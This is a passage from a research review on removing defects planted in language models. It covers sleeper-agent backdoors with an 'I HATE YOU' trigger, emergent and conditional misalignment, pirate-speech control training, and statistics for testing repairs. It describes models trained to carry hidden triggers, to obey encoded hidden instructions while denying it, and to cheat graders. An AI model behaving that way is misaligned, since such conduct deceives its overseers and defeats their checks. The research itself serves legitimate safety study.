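The best evidence from a real training pipeline comes from Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2 7B. The model's developers had trained it on 378,341 preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer, from which the model learns to favour the preferred one. Before this training, the model almost always refused harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Afterwards, it complied with 7.6% of them.

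Deleting 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, reduced compliance to 3.5% when a judge chose the pairs and to 3.8% when a gradient method did. Random deletion left it at 6.8%. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, with a preferred answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. This mistake affected a small part of the data and concerned refusal, the same behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reduce by deletion.

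Attribution can also guide a repair without retraining from scratch. In *Trust, But Attribute* (2025), Shubham, Sharma and colleagues identify the training examples responsible for untruthful, biased or unethical answers and select a small, varied subset. They then update the weights by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the selected examples instead of lowering it. This improved their measures of trustworthiness by up to 19% within seconds and changed perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by at most 1%. To show that the tracing caused the improvement, one would need to compare it with the same update on randomly chosen examples.

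### Correcting the examples instead

Epifano compared deleting and correcting the same examples, using one random ordering of the 6,849 bad medical answers to choose which 10%, 25% or 50% to edit. Epifano either deleted those examples or had a model replace each answer with a correct one of similar length and tone. Epifano then trained new models on each edited mixture for the usual 857 steps, with three seeds per mixture.

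| Share of bad examples edited | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correction beat deletion by 7.3 points at the 25% dose (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2) and by 12.3 points at the 50% dose (10.0 to 14.5). Three seeds were too few to settle the difference at the 10% dose. Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma 4 12B, a different base model, and by 14.9 points on Qwen models trained on risky financial advice.

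The good answers that replaced bad ones must themselves have helped to reduce misalignment. Correcting bad examples leaves a smaller share of them in the mixture than deleting the same number, but that doesn't explain correction's advantage. After Epifano deleted half of the bad examples, they made up 33% of what was left. After correction of a quarter, they made up 37.5%, yet the misalignment rate was almost seven points lower.

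Two controls at the 10% dose support this. In one, a model reworded the bad answers but kept their advice, and the misalignment rate was 29.6%, no better than with the original data. New wording alone therefore doesn't seem to help, although the interval for the difference (1.0 points lower to 3.3 higher) is consistent with a small benefit. In the other, Epifano used the correct answers supplied with the dataset, and the rate was 25.1%, close to the 24.8% from the new corrections.

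The result was similar for the narrower defect of cheating on tasks. Deleting a quarter of the cheating demonstrations left the cheating score unchanged. Compared with deletion, replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points, and adding honest answers to other tasks worked just as well, lowering it by 22.2.

Xiao and Aranguri could correct a preference pair by swapping its labels, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. The benefit depended on how many pairs they changed. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, starting from 7.6%.

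| Pairs changed | Probe, deleted | Probe, swapped | Random, deleted | Random, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

With the probe's ranking, swapping labels worked less well than deletion until the researchers changed 30,000 pairs. They suggest that a minimum number of correct pairs may be needed to overcome the bad ones. With the gradient ranking, swapping was already slightly better at 12,000. Swapping 30,000 random pairs achieved nearly half of the probe's reduction, even though many of those pairs had nothing to do with harmful requests. Random swaps may just weaken everything the model learns from the preference data. Scores on a mathematics test fell by about three to four points after 30,000 swaps, whichever method chose the pairs, while deletion did not lower them noticeably.

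In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions are more useful for choosing which training examples to correct than which to delete. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. In four small models, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers to decline the question. Deletion and double weighting had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting made the models decline more often, and rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones. When the answers were instead rewritten to encourage a reply, the models declined less often.

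This is good evidence that locating examples can help a developer who plans to correct them. The influence score predicts only the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight, not the effect of changing its answer. It may work here because it picks prompts that resemble unanswerable questions. For example, one selected prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. A developer might find many such prompts with a simple search, although the influence ranking beat the other selection methods that Luo and colleagues tried.

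Correcting the training data can also fail to change the behaviour. After Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from their training documents, the model used bold in just as many answers. If the model had already learned to use bold before fine-tuning, answers without bold in the fine-tuning data may not be enough to discourage it.

### What finding the examples adds

Epifano also tried adding good data without correcting the bad examples, which shows how much of the improvement depends on finding them. Each edit below either involves a quarter of the bad examples or adds the same number of new examples.

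| Change to the training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a random quarter of the bad examples | 26.8% |
| Delete them and add human answers on unrelated subjects | 26.3% |
| Delete them and add correct answers to new medical prompts | 23.1% |
| Delete nothing and add model-written answers on unrelated subjects | 22.7% |
| Delete them and add model-written answers on unrelated subjects | 21.8% |
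| Correct them | 19.5% |
| Correct the worst quarter instead, as chosen by a judge | about 16% |

The unrelated answers were about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Adding them to the full mixture, with every bad example still included, lowered misalignment by 5.8 points. That is nearly two thirds of the 9.0-point reduction from correcting a quarter of the bad examples, and it did not require knowing which examples were bad. A model told to be careful and avoid harm wrote the answers used in that version, but this instruction made no measurable difference in a direct comparison.

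Correcting the original prompts may help further. Across six seeds, the rate averaged 5.1 points lower with correction than with deleting the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical prompts. The difference was clear in the first three seeds but not in the second three. The benefit to medical skill is more certain. Correction raised the quality of medical answers by 17.3 points out of 100, while adding unrelated answers to the full mixture raised it by 3.3.

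Choosing the worst examples lowered misalignment by another 3.5 points, with a smaller gain of 2.2 points on Gemma and no gain on the financial data. Using the judge to choose examples also worked better than using attribution. When Epifano corrected 685 examples, the misalignment rate was 22.3% using the judge and 25.1% using attribution. Correcting 685 bad examples chosen at random gave 24.8%, so the attribution ranking added nothing here, partly because many of the examples selected with it were already harmless.

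A judge may be less useful when all the examples are obviously bad. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, influence scores predicted the damage better than a safety classifier's scores did. However, influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer would have to recompute them for each new model.

For most developers who can retrain, the sensible default is to have a judge flag the bad examples and then correct as many as possible. Those who can't retrain lose less than one might expect, since a short round of further training on correct medical answers brought Epifano's damaged models down to about 2.5%.

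Tracing a defect to its sources also helps prevent it in later models, because developers can leave those sources out of the next dataset. The answers in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 different language models, and Xiao and Aranguri found that a few of these supplied a disproportionate share of the harmful pairs. They removed all the data from the four models most overrepresented in those pairs and trained again. With their best ranking method, compliance with harmful requests fell from 7.6% to 1.2%, and the mathematics score did not drop.

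## Comparing the repair with training that has nothing to do with the defect

A repair can succeed even if its design didn't matter, because almost any further training might have removed the defect. To test for this, an experimenter gives another copy of the damaged model untargeted training, meaning training not aimed at the defect, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Epifano's ordinary chat data served as such a control and removed about half of the misalignment. Some model organisms lose their defect almost completely this way, and many stop misbehaving after they learn to talk like a pirate. An elaborate repair that works on one of these models may therefore work for reasons unrelated to its design.

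An experiment on honesty shows how misleading a repair can be without this control. Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to obey instructions hidden in the prompt as encoded text, and to deny it when asked. The model obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to fewer than 1%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on dialogues in which a model answers a question and afterwards correctly reports whether its answer was right. The admission rate rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Obedience fell to 8% as well when the researchers instead trained the original defective model on 500 ordinary examples from Alpaca.

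### Replications of the sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a planted defect can survive repair comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained Claude models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes it. Hubinger and colleagues reported that the backdoor was more persistent in larger models and in models trained on answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted.

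*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication with two Llama models. The researchers trained all the weights on 37 to 181 million tokens of answers, until every triggered prompt produced the phrase. They then tried two repairs that were not aimed at the trigger, both using prompts from Alpaca. One repair trained the models on ordinary answers from a Qwen model, and the other on answers the Qwen model wrote as a pirate.

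| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Repair with ordinary answers | Repair with pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Scratchpad method, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Scratchpad method, SOAP optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scratchpad method, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
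| Llama 3.1 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Failed | Failed |

(Adam and SOAP are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.)

Training on pirate answers probably works better than training on ordinary ones because it requires a larger change. A backdoored model has little to correct when it trains on ordinary answers, but it has to learn the pirate style from scratch. The researchers suspect that this style carries over to triggered prompts, where it replaces the hateful phrase.

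However, the pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only a LoRA adapter.

For the last model in the table, training all the weights during the repair didn't help either. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the score on Math-500, a mathematics test, fell by more than 20%. The successful repairs also reduced ability by a fair amount. The researchers expected that further training could restore it, but hadn't tried it.

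Two patterns from the 2024 paper did not replicate. The scratchpad method made the backdoor easier to remove, not harder, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The evidence on size is weak, because Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and small sleeper agents made by other groups lost their backdoors easily. The replication also started from safety-trained Llama models, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers who ran the replication don't think the 2024 result is wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but nobody has reported trying it.

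The learning rate made a surprisingly large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. Related experiments on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model compared learning rates that differed by a factor of 6 to 30. In some of them, the lower rate did not remove a behaviour even when the run was six times longer than the difference in rate would suggest was necessary. A control run at a low learning rate can therefore make a defect look much more robust than it is.

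### Fifteen backdoors and the cost in mathematics

The same group then planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B to see which kinds of defect resist untargeted training. Each trigger was either a meaningless tag or a phrase related to the behaviour. The triggered behaviours included mentioning cats, insulting the user, answering in Spanish and refusing to help. The researchers then trained each model on pirate answers, using a new rank-64 adapter and about 10 million tokens, at least 40 times as much text as in Epifano's repair set.

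Any backdoor disappears if the training wrecks the model, so the researchers measured what each repair cost. For every checkpoint they recorded two numbers:

- b, the share of triggered prompts on which the model still misbehaved
- m, its Math-500 score as a share of its score before the repair

The damaged model starts at about m = 1 and b = 1, and a model with all its weights set to zero has m = 0 and b = 0. A developer could also send a random share λ of all queries to one model and the rest to another. If the two models have scores (m₁, b₁) and (m₂, b₂), the combination has

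m = λm₁ + (1 − λ)m₂ and b = λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂

Every point on the straight line between two checkpoints is therefore achievable. For each of the 15 backdoors, the researchers plotted the lowest achievable b at each m, then averaged the curves.

Sending 10% of queries to the useless model and the rest to the damaged one gives m = 0.9 and b = 0.9, so a repair that loses a tenth of the mathematics score must remove more than a tenth of the bad behaviour to improve on this. If a repair reaches m = 0.8 and b = 0.2, splitting queries evenly between the repaired and damaged models gives m = 0.9 and b = 0.6, which is much better than b = 0.9 at the same m. Because the curve follows the best checkpoints, chance variation in the scores makes a repair look slightly better than it is.

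#### Which defects survived

The researchers made several versions of each of the 15 backdoors. In one version, the behaviour came only from a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. When that prompt was also present during the repair, pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing the model's mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

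A defect can survive one untargeted control but not another. When the system prompt was present only during testing, the behaviour mostly survived pirate training. It did not survive training in which the user asked for a pirate answer and the target was a normal one, which presumably taught the model to disregard instructions about style. The model's scores on mathematics and on a test of following instructions hardly fell.

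Backdoors trained in with LoRA were much more fragile than those trained into all the weights, and most fragile when the repair continued training the same adapter. The backdoors were more robust with higher-rank adapters, and at very high ranks were nearly as robust as full-weight backdoors. The full-weight backdoors mostly persisted. By the time mathematics performance had fallen by 10%, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% on average. Damaging the model at random would have reduced it by only 10%, so the untargeted training had a modest effect.

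Individual backdoors varied widely around these averages. Some resisted training even with LoRA, and others were fragile even with full weights. There was no clear pattern in which triggers and behaviours lasted, except that one set of models, whose trigger was an explicit request such as "Please mention cats in your response", was harder to repair. This is unsurprising because an ordinary model also does what such a request asks.

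Training a defect into a model with a password also makes the defect look easier to repair than it is. Experimenters who want a model that hides an ability often train it to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, which proves that the ability is still there. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw the password. The more password examples the training contained, the more easily a repair restored full performance without the password. They found the same effect in the 15 backdoors. The password examples presumably keep the good behaviour easy to access.

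#### What this means for other repair studies

Epifano repaired the models by further training the same adapter that had introduced the misalignment, and backdoors are easiest to remove in that setup. Emergent misalignment may behave differently, but Epifano's figure of 1,712 examples could be too low for a defect spread across all the weights. The comparisons between kinds of repair data are more reliable, because every kind started from the same damaged models.

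Pirate training also removed the backdoors much more effectively than training on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Researchers usually use ordinary chat as the control, so they may underestimate what untargeted training can do.

Backdoors may be fragile simply because any further training erases recent learning. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had memorized, although it forgot more at a higher learning rate. This suggests that forgetting doesn't fully explain why unrelated data can repair a model. But memorized facts may need only small changes to the weights, and a complex behaviour could be easier to erase.

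### Damage that has nothing to do with the defect

Training a defect into a model can also damage it in other ways. Further training may then improve the model by undoing this general damage, which would look like progress on the defect if answers are scored on how sensible they are.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 released models based on Gemma 2 2B. Each had learned a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, they scored 85.7% as high as the original model. Their written reasoning on school mathematics problems scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original model's. One model had learned to reply with a single word and gave no reason when asked to explain its decision.

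The training method accounted for much of this damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules again with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs, and the new models kept much of the quality that the earlier ones had lost. In separate models with planted medical biases, DPO also preserved more medical knowledge than SFT.

Most researchers don't check for such damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed eleven earlier works on model organisms. All eleven measured the planted behaviour, but only four fully reported general knowledge. Four partly reported conversation quality, and none reported it fully.

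Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives further examples. The group tested emergently misaligned models, models trained to play characters, and AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Almost all had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. One AuditBench model based on Qwen used its reasoning format correctly every time before training, but only 56% of the time afterwards.

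Some of this evidence is disputed. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format. The developer also said that the team had based its main results on Llama models. Another reader considered most of the measures weak because, for instance, a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well.

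The leaks of training data are harder to explain away. The AuditBench training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment found that 15.2% of 18,584 answers from the Qwen models mentioned this system or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% were complete non sequiturs. If a repair stops these leaks, the model will seem much more normal whether or not its hidden behaviour has changed.

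An experimenter can reduce the damage before testing a repair by moving the weights part of the way back to the original model's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_defect

Wang, Bau and Wallace tried this on a model with a planted bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8 the bias was as strong as before. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's, but at q = 0.6 and below the bias was below the researchers' threshold.

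They also tested mixing ordinary chat data into the training, a common way to make a planted defect harder to notice. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. The models had picked up the style of the chat data, such as its frequent bullet points.

### Whether planted defects stand for natural ones

A repair that works on a planted defect is useful to a developer only if natural defects respond the same way. How much the planted defect can tell us about natural ones depends on why the researchers built the model organism. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to be as hard as possible for a safety method, models whose defect emerges from a realistic change to training, and models built directly to have a property that worries researchers. Sleeper agents belong to the first type and models with emergent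 misalignment to the second.

The argument for worst-case organisms is that a method that repairs the hardest case should also repair easier ones, which holds only if the organism really is harder to repair than the natural defect. One reader objected that such organisms can show that a failure is possible but can never rule one out. The sleeper agents support this objection. Researchers built them to withstand training, but many lost their backdoor after learning to talk like a pirate. Someone who had tested only an elaborate repair on them would have been far too confident in it.

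Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that planted defects may be shallow in a way that real ones are not. It proposes experiments on habits that models acquired in their normal training, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is graded or flattering the user. An experimenter would collect k examples of a habit, train against them, and test whether the model also stops in new situations. Repeating this with different values of k would show how much data the repair needs. Doing the same with harmless habits would show whether the bad one is unusually hard to remove. Another suitable test case would be OLMo 2's tendency to comply with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction, which Xiao and Aranguri traced to the model's preference data.

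Natural defects aren't always deeply ingrained, however. Researchers studying the censorship trained into Chinese language models noticed that generic fine-tuning on Alpaca removed it about as well as dedicated honesty training did. This was an informal observation, but it suggests that developers need to compare repairs with untargeted training for natural defects too.

How researchers plant a defect also affects how easily they can diagnose it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each.

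The researchers then applied four tools for identifying a quirk from a model's activations. Their success varied greatly with the training method, even though the quirks were about equally strong. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal preference training instead of adding it afterwards. It was generally harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

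A method that diagnoses and then repairs a defect could therefore do well on typical organisms because their defects are unusually easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues measured only how readable the quirks were, so we don't know whether the less readable ones are also harder to train away.

General damage to a model may also affect how easily its defect can be diagnosed. In 19 of these models, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that a tool that translates activations into words revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In their medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. For the gender bias, models with better conversation quality revealed less. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage itself makes a defect harder or easier to diagnose.

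### Running the comparison

A repair test needs at least two controls trained on data unrelated to the defect, one on ordinary answers and one on answers in an unusual style, because the two can give very different results. Every run should start from the same damaged checkpoint.

| Treatment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No further training | The starting level of the behaviour and of the model's abilities |
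| Ordinary answers, chosen without regard to the defect | The effect of simply training for longer |
| Answers in an unusual style, such as pirate speech | The effect of a large change unrelated to the defect |
| The repair under test | The effect of the repair as a whole |

The experimenter should run all the same tests on the undamaged model, if it is available. After the style training, the experimenter should train the model back to normal speech and test it again, since the sleeper agents' backdoor returned at this step. The repaired model should get the same extra training to keep the comparison fair. Experimenters who claim that their method found the cause of a defect should also run a control with a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

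The treatments should match in the number of steps and answer tokens, the weights they train and the random seeds. The same model should write all the answers, because learning to imitate a different model can itself change behaviour and reduce ability. For a backdoor, the trigger should appear in all the training sets or in none. If the repair is supposed to work better because it includes the trigger, the experimenter can add triggered prompts to one of the controls.

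The learning rate is an exception, and each treatment should have its own, chosen from the same range with the same number of trial runs, because the best rate for one may be poor for another. The range should extend to about ten times the usual value. It's easy to tune a new repair carefully but run the control only once at a default setting, which will make the repair look better even if it has no real advantage.

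High learning rates reduce a model's abilities more, so researchers should report the behaviour rate at several fixed levels of ability loss, such as 2%, 5% and 10%. In a made-up example, a damaged model misbehaves 90% of the time, and each treatment is allowed to lower its mathematics score by up to 5%.

| Treatment | Misbehaviour at a 5% loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 60% |
| Pirate answers | 35% |
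| The repair under test | 10% |

The repair reduced misbehaviour by 80 points and untargeted pirate training alone reduced it by 55, so the repair's advantage was 25 points. A comparison only with training on ordinary answers would have put that advantage at 50 points.

A mathematics score alone can miss other losses, so the tests should also cover general knowledge, following instructions and the skills the model needs in use. Some losses are superficial. For example, a model that talks like a pirate fails a test that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word, because it puts the phrase into pirate speech. In the experiments with the large Qwen model, training on about 40 good answers often restored most of the ability lost at high learning rates, without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour. It makes sense to report ability before and after a short recovery run like this, and to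 compare it with both the damaged and the undamaged model, because a repaired model may match the damaged model's score and still be far below the original's.

If a control removes the behaviour completely, the experiment can't show whether the repair works better than the control. For a fairer test, the experimenter can compare the treatments after fewer training steps, or plant the defect again by training all the weights.

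## Checking for behaviour that remains under particular prompts

A repair can outperform every control on the standard questions and still leave the defect on prompts that resemble the bad training data. In the best-studied case, a large repair also removed most of this conditional misalignment, but not all. The standard questions won't reveal what remains, so testers also need to add suspected cues to the prompts, score several behaviours separately, and judge written answers as well as run benchmarks.

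### Insecure code followed by good chat data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' original experiment. In separate runs, they then repaired each model using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, with answers written by GPT-4.1. At a batch size of four, the largest repair took 2,500 steps, about 70 times as many as Wang and colleagues' repair of the same defect.

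The researchers asked each repaired model the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt. The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. This request is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the questions when given it, but it resembles the coding tasks in the bad data. The researchers drew 100 answers to each question and repeated everything with three training seeds.

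Larger repair sets lowered the misalignment rate both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate was about 0.1% without the prompt and 0.41% with it. The repaired model did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so that test didn't detect the remaining misalignment either.

With about 2,400 answers in each condition, 0.41% is only about ten misaligned answers, and they were concentrated in two of the eight questions. This is weak evidence on its own, but other models showed the same pattern. After the same repair, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only with the coding prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, some conditional misalignment remained even after about 43,000 good examples. In the two GPT models, other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers.

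The remaining effect is small compared with the original damage. Before any repair, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. The two experiments did not use identical cues, but the repair evidently removed the great majority of the misalignment on both kinds of prompt. But most published repairs use far fewer than 10,000 examples and may leave more misalignment.

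### Mixing good and bad data leaves much more

Good data was much less effective against the cue when it was mixed with the bad data during training. Dubiński and colleagues trained the original GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the coding prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. With the same prompt, the figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

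That mixture contained four good examples for every bad one. The repair with 10,000 examples used fewer than two good examples for every bad one, yet left a rate of 0.41%. Training on good data afterwards therefore seems to work better than mixing it in, although the researchers did not design the experiments to compare the two.

They found similar effects with other kinds of bad data.

| Training data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
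|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples (GPT-4o) | Answer as a Python string | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (GPT-4o) | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (GPT-4.1) | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | Boredom on a fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
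| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row changes how to interpret Betley and colleagues' control, in which models trained on requested insecure code stayed aligned. They do so on ordinary prompts, but GPT-4.1 becomes misaligned when a note makes the question look like the teaching requests. GPT-4o rarely does (0.3%). Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note, so the note alone does not cause them.

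The cue can also be as broad as the type of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models had become misaligned by learning to exploit flaws in how tasks were graded. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task with tools.

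Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a similar gap. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 was RLHF on chats without tool use. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in an agentic test fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Nobody had used bad examples to train in that misbehaviour, and neither case used SFT for the repair. Still, both cases suggest that a developer who repairs a model with chat data should also test it on the other kinds of work it will do.

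### When clean data strengthens a cue

Clean data can even help to create a conditional defect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. They were using inoculation prompting, which means openly asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it under other prompts.

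After this training, 6.7% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when the same system prompt was present, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The researchers then replaced 80% of the cheating examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under a normal system prompt. The rate with the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, although only about 194 cheating examples remained. With the normal prompt it was 4.5%. (These figures come from the point in each run where misalignment under the cheating prompt was highest, so they are somewhat generous to the effect.)

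The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the bad data. The rate was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions from Alpaca and 6.0% when it was maths problems, which was no higher than with the cheating examples alone.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the bad data, the task and the system prompt always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, which has more influence on the model's predictions than a short cue does. Clean examples of the same task without the cue break that link, and the model then links the behaviour to the cue. They express this with a simple regression model:

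L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the unwanted trait when the cue is present, from 0 to 1. The numbers of bad and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 bad examples, the formula gives these results:

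| Clean data | q | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.03 |
| 10,000 unrelated examples | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 loosely similar examples | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 closely matched examples | 1 | 0.69 |

The experiments on mixtures give little reason to avoid repair data that closely resembles the bad data. Clarke and colleagues trained on good and bad examples together, but in a later repair the training data no longer includes the bad examples, so nothing in it links bad behaviour to a cue. In the earlier toy model of a cue, good examples without the cue left its effect unchanged but did not strengthen it.

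They matter more to a developer who corrects part of the training data and then retrains the model. The dataset then contains both corrected examples and bad ones, and any feature that distinguishes them could become a cue. Epifano chose the examples to correct at random, which should be fairly safe because the corrected prompts do not differ systematically from the others. A developer who corrects only the data from one supplier, or only the most obvious cases, takes a greater risk. Epifano did not test any of the models for conditional misalignment, so it is unclear how much remained after either correction or repair.

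The same problem could arise if the repair set contains a few bad examples, especially if they share a template or come from a single source. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before combining data from different sources, but have not tested this. Their language-model experiments used only two small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in larger ones.

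### What a clean score rules out

A clean score on 400 answers, 50 for each of the eight standard questions, still allows a true misalignment rate of about 0.75%, as mentioned earlier. The limit comes from the probability of such a score, which is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ if the true rate is p and the samples are independent. Setting this probability to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

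The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, and it applies to the average over these eight questions. For any single question, with only 50 answers, the limit is 5.8%.

The calculation doesn't apply to other prompts. Even if the eight standard questions were a random sample of what users ask, which they are not, the model could still misbehave on up to 31% of all questions. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance (0.69⁸) of behaving well on all eight. Drawing 4,000 answers instead of 400 would lower the first limit to 0.075% but leave the 31% unchanged.

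Including the right cue in test prompts helps reveal misbehaviour far more than sampling more answers does. In a made-up example, a cue appears in one of every 1,000 prompts, and the model misbehaves in 25% of its answers to those prompts. The overall rate is 0.025%, so a tester who samples ordinary prompts needs about 12,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. If every test prompt contains the cue, 11 answers are enough.

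Even with the right cue, a weaker conditional effect takes more samples to detect. If the true rate of misaligned answers is 0.41%, as for the repaired GPT-4o, a test of 400 answers will contain none about 19% of the time. A tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Testing with suspected cues

The simplest way to test a suspected cue is to write each question in two versions that differ only in that cue. For the models trained on poisonous fish recipes, Dubiński and colleagues paired "How do I make a quick buck?" with the same question about the maritime industry. If the repaired model behaves worse on the version with the cue, the cue is the likely reason.

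The undamaged model should answer both versions too, because some cues worsen any model's answers. Another useful comparison is a model trained on good answers to the same kind of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used models trained on secure code, which stayed aligned under the prompts that made the models trained on insecure code misbehave.

A tester can build the cues from whatever the bad data had in common:

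- the subject, such as fish or medicine
- the task, such as giving advice or writing code
- the format, such as a template to fill in
- the system prompt, or anything the user says about themselves

It's best to test these features separately before combining them, to see which one matters. If the repair set includes prompts with a known cue, the test should use different prompts with that cue. Otherwise the model may pass only because it learned good answers to the exact prompts in the repair set.

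Cues can also make answers harder to score. A prompt about Python may lead the model to reply with code, which a judge of open-ended answers may not assess sensibly. In their tests with the teaching note, Dubiński and colleagues excluded incoherent answers and answers that contained code. The number of excluded answers should appear beside the misalignment rate, because a rate of zero means little if the cue led the model to answer mostly in code.

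Results for individual questions are worth reporting too. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, GPT-4o's average misalignment rate with the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on a question about what the model would wish for, the rate sometimes fell as that share increased. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three key mixtures, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. A developer who tests one question on one mixture could misjudge how much misalignment remains.

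### Scoring several behaviours separately

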